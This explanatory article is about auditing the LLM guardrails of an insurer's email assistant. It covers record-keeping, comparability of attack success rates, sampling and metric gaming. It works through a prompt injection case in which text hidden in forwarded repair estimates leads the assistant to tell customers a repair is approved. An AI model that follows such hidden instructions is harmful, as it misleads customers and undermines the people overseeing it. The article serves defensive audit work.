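Published audit guidance is uneven on guardrails. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) include a control called "Guardrails", but its five checks are so general that an auditor could use almost the same wording for a firewall. They cover only whether the company has documented, implemented, measured and reviewed its measures, and whether those measures comply with the rules.

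Other parts of the document are more useful. Auditors should confirm that red-team results lead to better input filters, and follow every finding in the latest penetration test until the company has closed or mitigated it. Another control calls for updates to detection tools and threat signatures at least weekly, compared with the quarterly updates reported for AIUC-1. But auditors need only confirm that the company "regularly" updates its custom rules against prompt injection.

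### The records in order

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, sells a toolkit that pairs AI controls with the evidence an auditor might request. The ISACA Tokyo Chapter's *Providing information on AI governance* (2025) describes it as a practical workbook of questions, assessment methods and required evidence. According to ISACA's *A Toolkit to Facilitate AI Governance*, people who set policies can use the toolkit to design them, internal auditors can use it to test whether the controls operate, and the teams that do the work can use the suggested evidence to improve their processes.

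For the insurer, this approach and the Cloud Security Alliance's checks suggest ten records:

| Record | Owner | Claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source list, with review dates | Threat intelligence lead | The team looks where new techniques appear |
| Intelligence requirements, with earlier versions | Threat intelligence lead | The team decided in advance which threats matter to its systems |
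| Triage log, including rejected reports and the reasons | Analysts | Somebody assessed every report that arrived |
| Finding record | Red-team lead | The attack works on the insurer's system under stated conditions |
| Change ticket | Guardrail engineer | A named person took on a specific fix, with a deadline |
| Test results before and after, with false positives | Test engineer | The change stops more attacks, at a known cost to harmless traffic |
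| Approval | Risk manager | Someone who didn't build the change saw the results and agreed to release it |
| Release and rollback logs | Operations team | The approved version went live at a known time, and the team could withdraw it |
| Retest | Red-team tester | The fix works in the live system |
| Accepted risks, with expiry dates | Manager whose department would bear the loss | Management knows what remains and will reconsider it |

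Teams are most likely to neglect recording their reasons for rejecting reports. Without those reasons, an auditor can't tell a report the team considered and rejected from one that nobody opened. The team also needs the reasons to decide which reports to reopen when the assistant gains a new tool.

Software can produce much of this evidence. The analyst queue that Swanda and colleagues describe shows when each report arrived, which techniques it covers and how far an analyst has got with it. The system also creates tickets, and every signature release has a unique tag. An auditor could confirm that the software applied its scoring formula correctly, but would have to read some archived reports to judge the formula itself.

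The times in these records have to be reliable. Suppose a manager approves a release at 11:00 and it goes out at noon, but the release server's clock is two hours slow. The log will show the release at 10:00, so it would look unapproved. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that systems share a reliable time source, that nobody can alter or delete audit records undetected, and that logs of the model's output include the model's version. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* also recommends logging the version, because this makes faults easier to trace.

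### One finding from start to finish

Suppose a software vendor publishes an advisory about instructions hidden in documents. Readers can't see them, but software that extracts the text passes them to the model. The insurer's assistant reads repair estimates that customers forward from garages. A dishonest garage could use the technique to make the assistant tell a customer that the insurer has approved a repair. This is a medium finding on the insurer's scale because the attack changes what the assistant tells customers but doesn't obtain data or money.

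The insurer's records might show the following:

| Time | Event | Record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 January, 21:00 | The vendor publishes the advisory | The advisory itself |
| 13 January, 02:00 | The insurer's software collects it from a source on the list | Collection log |
| 13 January, 09:40 | An analyst accepts it because the assistant reads documents | Triage log, entry 212 |
| 13 January, 14:10 | A tester reproduces the attack in 18 of 200 attempts on guardrail version 16 | Finding 31 |
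| 13 January, 16:30 | The assistant stops opening attachments, and employees handle them instead | Change 118 |
| 20 January, 10:00 | Version 17, with a retrained filter, enters shadow deployment | Change 124 |
| 4 February, 17:00 | The shadow deployment ends after 10,000 harmless emails with attachments; version 16 wrongly flagged 10 and version 17 flagged 18 | Test report for change 124 |
| 5 February, 11:00 | The risk manager approves version 17 | Approval on change 124 |
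| 5 February, 12:00 | The gradual release begins, and it finishes on 8 February | Release log |
| 9 February, 15:00 | The tester repeats the attack on the live version, and 1 of 200 attempts succeeds | Retest of finding 31 |
| 9 February, 16:30 | The claims director accepts the remaining risk until 10 May | Risk register, entry 9 |
| 9 February, 17:00 | The assistant starts opening attachments again | Change 118, closed |

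The success rate fell from 9% to 0.5%, and the false positive rate for emails with attachments rose from 0.10% to 0.18%. The insurer receives about 20,000 of these emails a month, so the new version will block about 16 more harmless ones. That seems a reasonable trade-off, since an employee can deal with 16 emails in an hour or two.

One success in 200 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.8%, and a dishonest garage can keep trying. The claims director therefore needs a better reason than the low success rate to accept the risk.

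The director has two safeguards that an auditor would call compensating controls, because they limit the harm when another control fails. The payment system ignores anything the assistant tells customers, and ordinary software adds a line to every reply explaining that an approval counts only if it appears in the customer's online account. GAO tells auditors to obtain evidence that compensating controls work. The auditor could check a sample of replies for that line and verify that the insurer has not paid for any repair that only the assistant approved.

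### Whether the two success rates are comparable

Before accepting that successful attacks fell from 18 of 200 to 1 of 200, an auditor should find out how the tester counted them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that people often draw conclusions about safety by comparing attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* likens this to a medical trial that reports three-year survival for the old treatment and two-year survival for the new one. The new treatment could look better even if it made no difference, and adding more patients wouldn't fix the comparison.

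The number of attempts can cause the same problem. Suppose an attack works in 0.94% of single attempts. If the first test makes ten independent attempts per document and counts a success when any of them works, the success rate will be about 9% (1 − 0.9906¹⁰). If the second test makes one attempt per document, the rate will be 0.94%. The insurer would report an almost tenfold improvement without having changed the guardrail.

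How testers decide whether an attack succeeded also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the outcome a tester cares about from the judge, the person or program that decides whether each attack worked. If the insurer's program searches replies only for the word "approved", it will miss a reply that tells the customer to "go ahead with the repair". An update that changed the assistant's phrasing could then lower the measured success rate without stopping any attacks.

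The insurer's two tests should therefore use the same attacker goal, assistant settings, number of attempts and judge. They should use the same 200 documents, or two sets made in the same way. The engineers must keep these documents out of the filter's training data. The auditor can ask for the raw replies and read 20 or 30 of them to check whether the judge was right.

### Tracing the finding forwards and backwards

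To trace the finding forwards, the auditor starts with the advisory on the vendor's website and looks for it in the collection log, then follows triage entry 212 to finding 31, the two changes, the approval, the release, the retest and the accepted risk. Each record should contain the number of the next, and the times should be in a sensible order.

To trace a guardrail update backwards, the auditor starts with the release log, which shows that version 17 went live on 5 February. The auditor then asks who approved the release, which test results that person saw, which finding prompted the change and where the finding came from.

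The two directions catch different failures. Tracing forwards tests what GAO calls completeness, which here means that the team recorded everything it should have. It can reveal that the team overlooked an advisory, which tracing backwards would miss because there would be no change to start from. Tracing backwards tests validity, meaning that the recorded events happened and followed the company's procedures. If an engineer loosened the guardrail without a ticket, the auditor could find that change by tracing backwards, but no advisory would lead to it.

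The auditor checks the temporary restriction separately because customers relied on it for protection for almost four weeks. The assistant's tool logs should show no opened attachments between 16:30 on 13 January and 17:00 on 9 February. If they show 340, the restriction was documented but didn't work.

### Sampling

An auditor rarely has time to trace every report, so the auditor traces a sample. The auditor first needs to know that the list of reports is complete, because nobody can find missing entries by sampling the ones that are there. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to verify that inventories and change records are complete, for example by comparing them with code repositories and deployment logs. If the insurer's servers recorded 40 guardrail releases in a year and the team has 37 change tickets, the auditor should ask about the other three before sampling.

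The auditor can check the triage log against outside sources in a similar way. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so a team that follows it should log about 12 updates a year. The auditor could also choose ten well-known advisories from the period, without telling the team in advance, and look for each one in the log.

The sample size determines what the auditor can conclude. Suppose the insurer assessed 1,200 reports in a year and 5% of the entries have no reason for the decision. A random sample of 25 has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) of including at least one faulty entry, and a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance. An auditor who finds no faults in 60 entries can therefore be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero.

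Random sampling works badly for rare, serious cases. If the insurer had four critical findings among 90, a random sample of 15 would miss all four almost half the time. The auditor should examine all four and sample the rest. The sample should include entries from every month, because a team that neglected the process until shortly before the audit could have excellent records for the last few weeks.

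The auditor also needs a separate sample of rejected reports. An analyst from another team could reassess 30 of them without seeing the original decisions. If that analyst accepts six, the company has evidence that its triage is too strict, or that its intelligence requirements are too vague for two people to apply the same way.

### Measures worth reporting

Managers and auditors also need a few figures that summarise a year's work. In the example, the insurer took 12 hours and 40 minutes from publication to triage, 19 and a half hours to temporary protection, and almost 28 days to a verified fix. It can report these three intervals for all its findings, along with the share of relevant techniques that have a test and the number of findings it reopened.

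The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that companies define such measures for vulnerabilities and discuss the results with the people concerned. Its guidelines give patching critical vulnerabilities within 15 days as an example of a deadline a company might set.

A team under pressure to improve these figures can do so without improving security:

| Measure | How a team can game it | How an auditor can check |
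| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from publication to triage | Start the clock when an analyst opens the report, or reject reports in bulk | Use the publisher's date, and read a sample of rejections |
| Time to temporary protection | Release a signature that matches only the published example | Try a reworded attack while the protection is in place |
| Time to verified fix | Close findings before the retest, or accept the risk to stop the clock | Look for the retest, and count accepted risks separately |
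| Share of relevant techniques with a test | Declare untested techniques irrelevant, or count one weak test | Read the reasons for exclusions, and check each test's date, version and variations |
| Reopened findings | Record a recurrence as a new finding, or never retest | Search for findings with the same technique and entry point, and count the retests |

The average time to a fix can mislead, even unintentionally, because it leaves out open findings. If a team has fixed nine findings in ten days each and left a tenth open for 200 days, its average is ten days. Fixing the tenth would raise the average to at least 29 days, which gives the team a reason to leave it open. Reporting the age of every open finding next to the average removes that incentive.

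Coverage is even easier to inflate. A team that has tested 12 of 20 relevant techniques has 60% coverage. If it declares the other eight irrelevant, its coverage rises to 100% without any further testing. Some exclusions will be legitimate, so the auditor has to read the reasons for them.

Few reopened findings can mean that the fixes last or that nobody checks them. If the insurer retested all 50 fixes and reopened 2 findings, there is good evidence that most fixes held at the time of the retest. If it retested only three and reopened none, there is almost no evidence about the other 47. If the team has started testing more often, managers who treat a rise in reopened findings as a failure will discourage the tests that reveal broken fixes.

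### Common gaps

A team may test one build of a guardrail, make a small correction and release another. The test report and release log might both list "version 17" even though the filter has changed. A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can reveal this because even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The insurer can record the hash in the test report, the approval and the release log, and the auditor can compare all three. The settings need the same check, because a test with a blocking threshold of 0.7 is weak evidence of how a live system that blocks only above 0.8 behaves.

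A vendor can change its model or filter without notice, so even a complete log of the insurer's own changes can miss vendor updates. Internal Auditor's *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* reports that COSO, a body that publishes widely used guidance on internal controls, lists frequent system changes among generative AI's new risks, alongside prompt manipulation. An auditor can look for the model version in the output logs and ask what the insurer did each time it changed. If the vendor doesn't disclose versions, the insurer's scheduled tests become the main evidence, and their dates show how long a change could have gone unnoticed.

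A supplier's audit report may not fill this gap. GAO explains that such a report can use the "carve-out" method, which excludes the controls of the supplier's own subcontractors. If a guardrail vendor rents its underlying model from another company, a report on the vendor may leave out the model. GAO tells auditors to test excluded services in the same way when they matter to the audit. Auditors should also check that the report covers the right period and that the customer has put in place any controls the supplier expects of it.

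The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* include checks on whether vendors have to prove that they have resolved problems and whether past audit reports lead to change requests. For the insurer, that could mean asking its vendor for the hidden-document test results on the version customers use, because an assurance that the vendor has "addressed the issue" would not be enough.

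If the engineer who built a filter also chooses the test attacks, judges the results and approves the release, one mistaken assumption can affect every step. For example, an engineer who thinks hidden text occurs only in PDFs will train and test the filter only on PDFs, then approve it. GAO recommends dividing work so that no one person controls all its critical stages.

A company with two security staff can't have a separate team for every step. It could have one person build the fix and the other attack it, then ask a manager from another department to approve the release. An outside tester could repeat a few of the tests each quarter.

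The auditors need independence too. Internal auditors get it by reporting to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) discuss this arrangement for developers of the most advanced AI. If the insurer's head of AI decided which findings the internal auditors could see, their report would be much weaker evidence.

**Emergency changes.** During an attack, a team may release a signature before anyone approves it. That can be the right decision, but somebody should review the signature within a day or two and record the result. The auditor should compare the emergency releases in the log with these reviews. The "Exception Management" control in the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines is supposed to cover emergencies, but its checks are almost identical to those of the previous control, on detecting unexpected changes. An auditor who used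 only those checks would not ask who approved an emergency signature. Some relevant checks appear under a different control, on unauthorised changes.

### What a clean audit does not prove

A clean audit is evidence that a company followed a reasonable process during a past period, but it doesn't prove that the guardrail will stop the next attack.

The audit examines how a company responded to the weaknesses it knew about, so it can miss differences in how well guardrails resist attack. Two insurers could each handle 40 findings on time, keep every record in the table and pass the same audit, even though a skilled tester might get past one insurer's guardrail in 20 minutes and fail to get past the other's in a week.

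The result also depends on what the auditor agreed to examine. An audit of the email assistant provides no evidence about another department's chatbot.

Fresh attacks can supply some of the missing evidence, as the technical tests for AIUC-1 do. But the Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC helps the company close gaps before those tests, so the company may do better in them than it did during the rest of the year.

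The insurer's auditor could hire a tester to attack the live assistant for two days without warning the guardrail team. If an attack succeeds with a technique that had been in ATLAS for six months but isn't in the triage log, the process has failed. If the log shows that the team tested the technique and accepted the remaining risk, the process worked, but the claims director should reconsider that decision. If nobody has described the technique before, the process may not be at fault, but the insurer should still restrict the assistant the same day.
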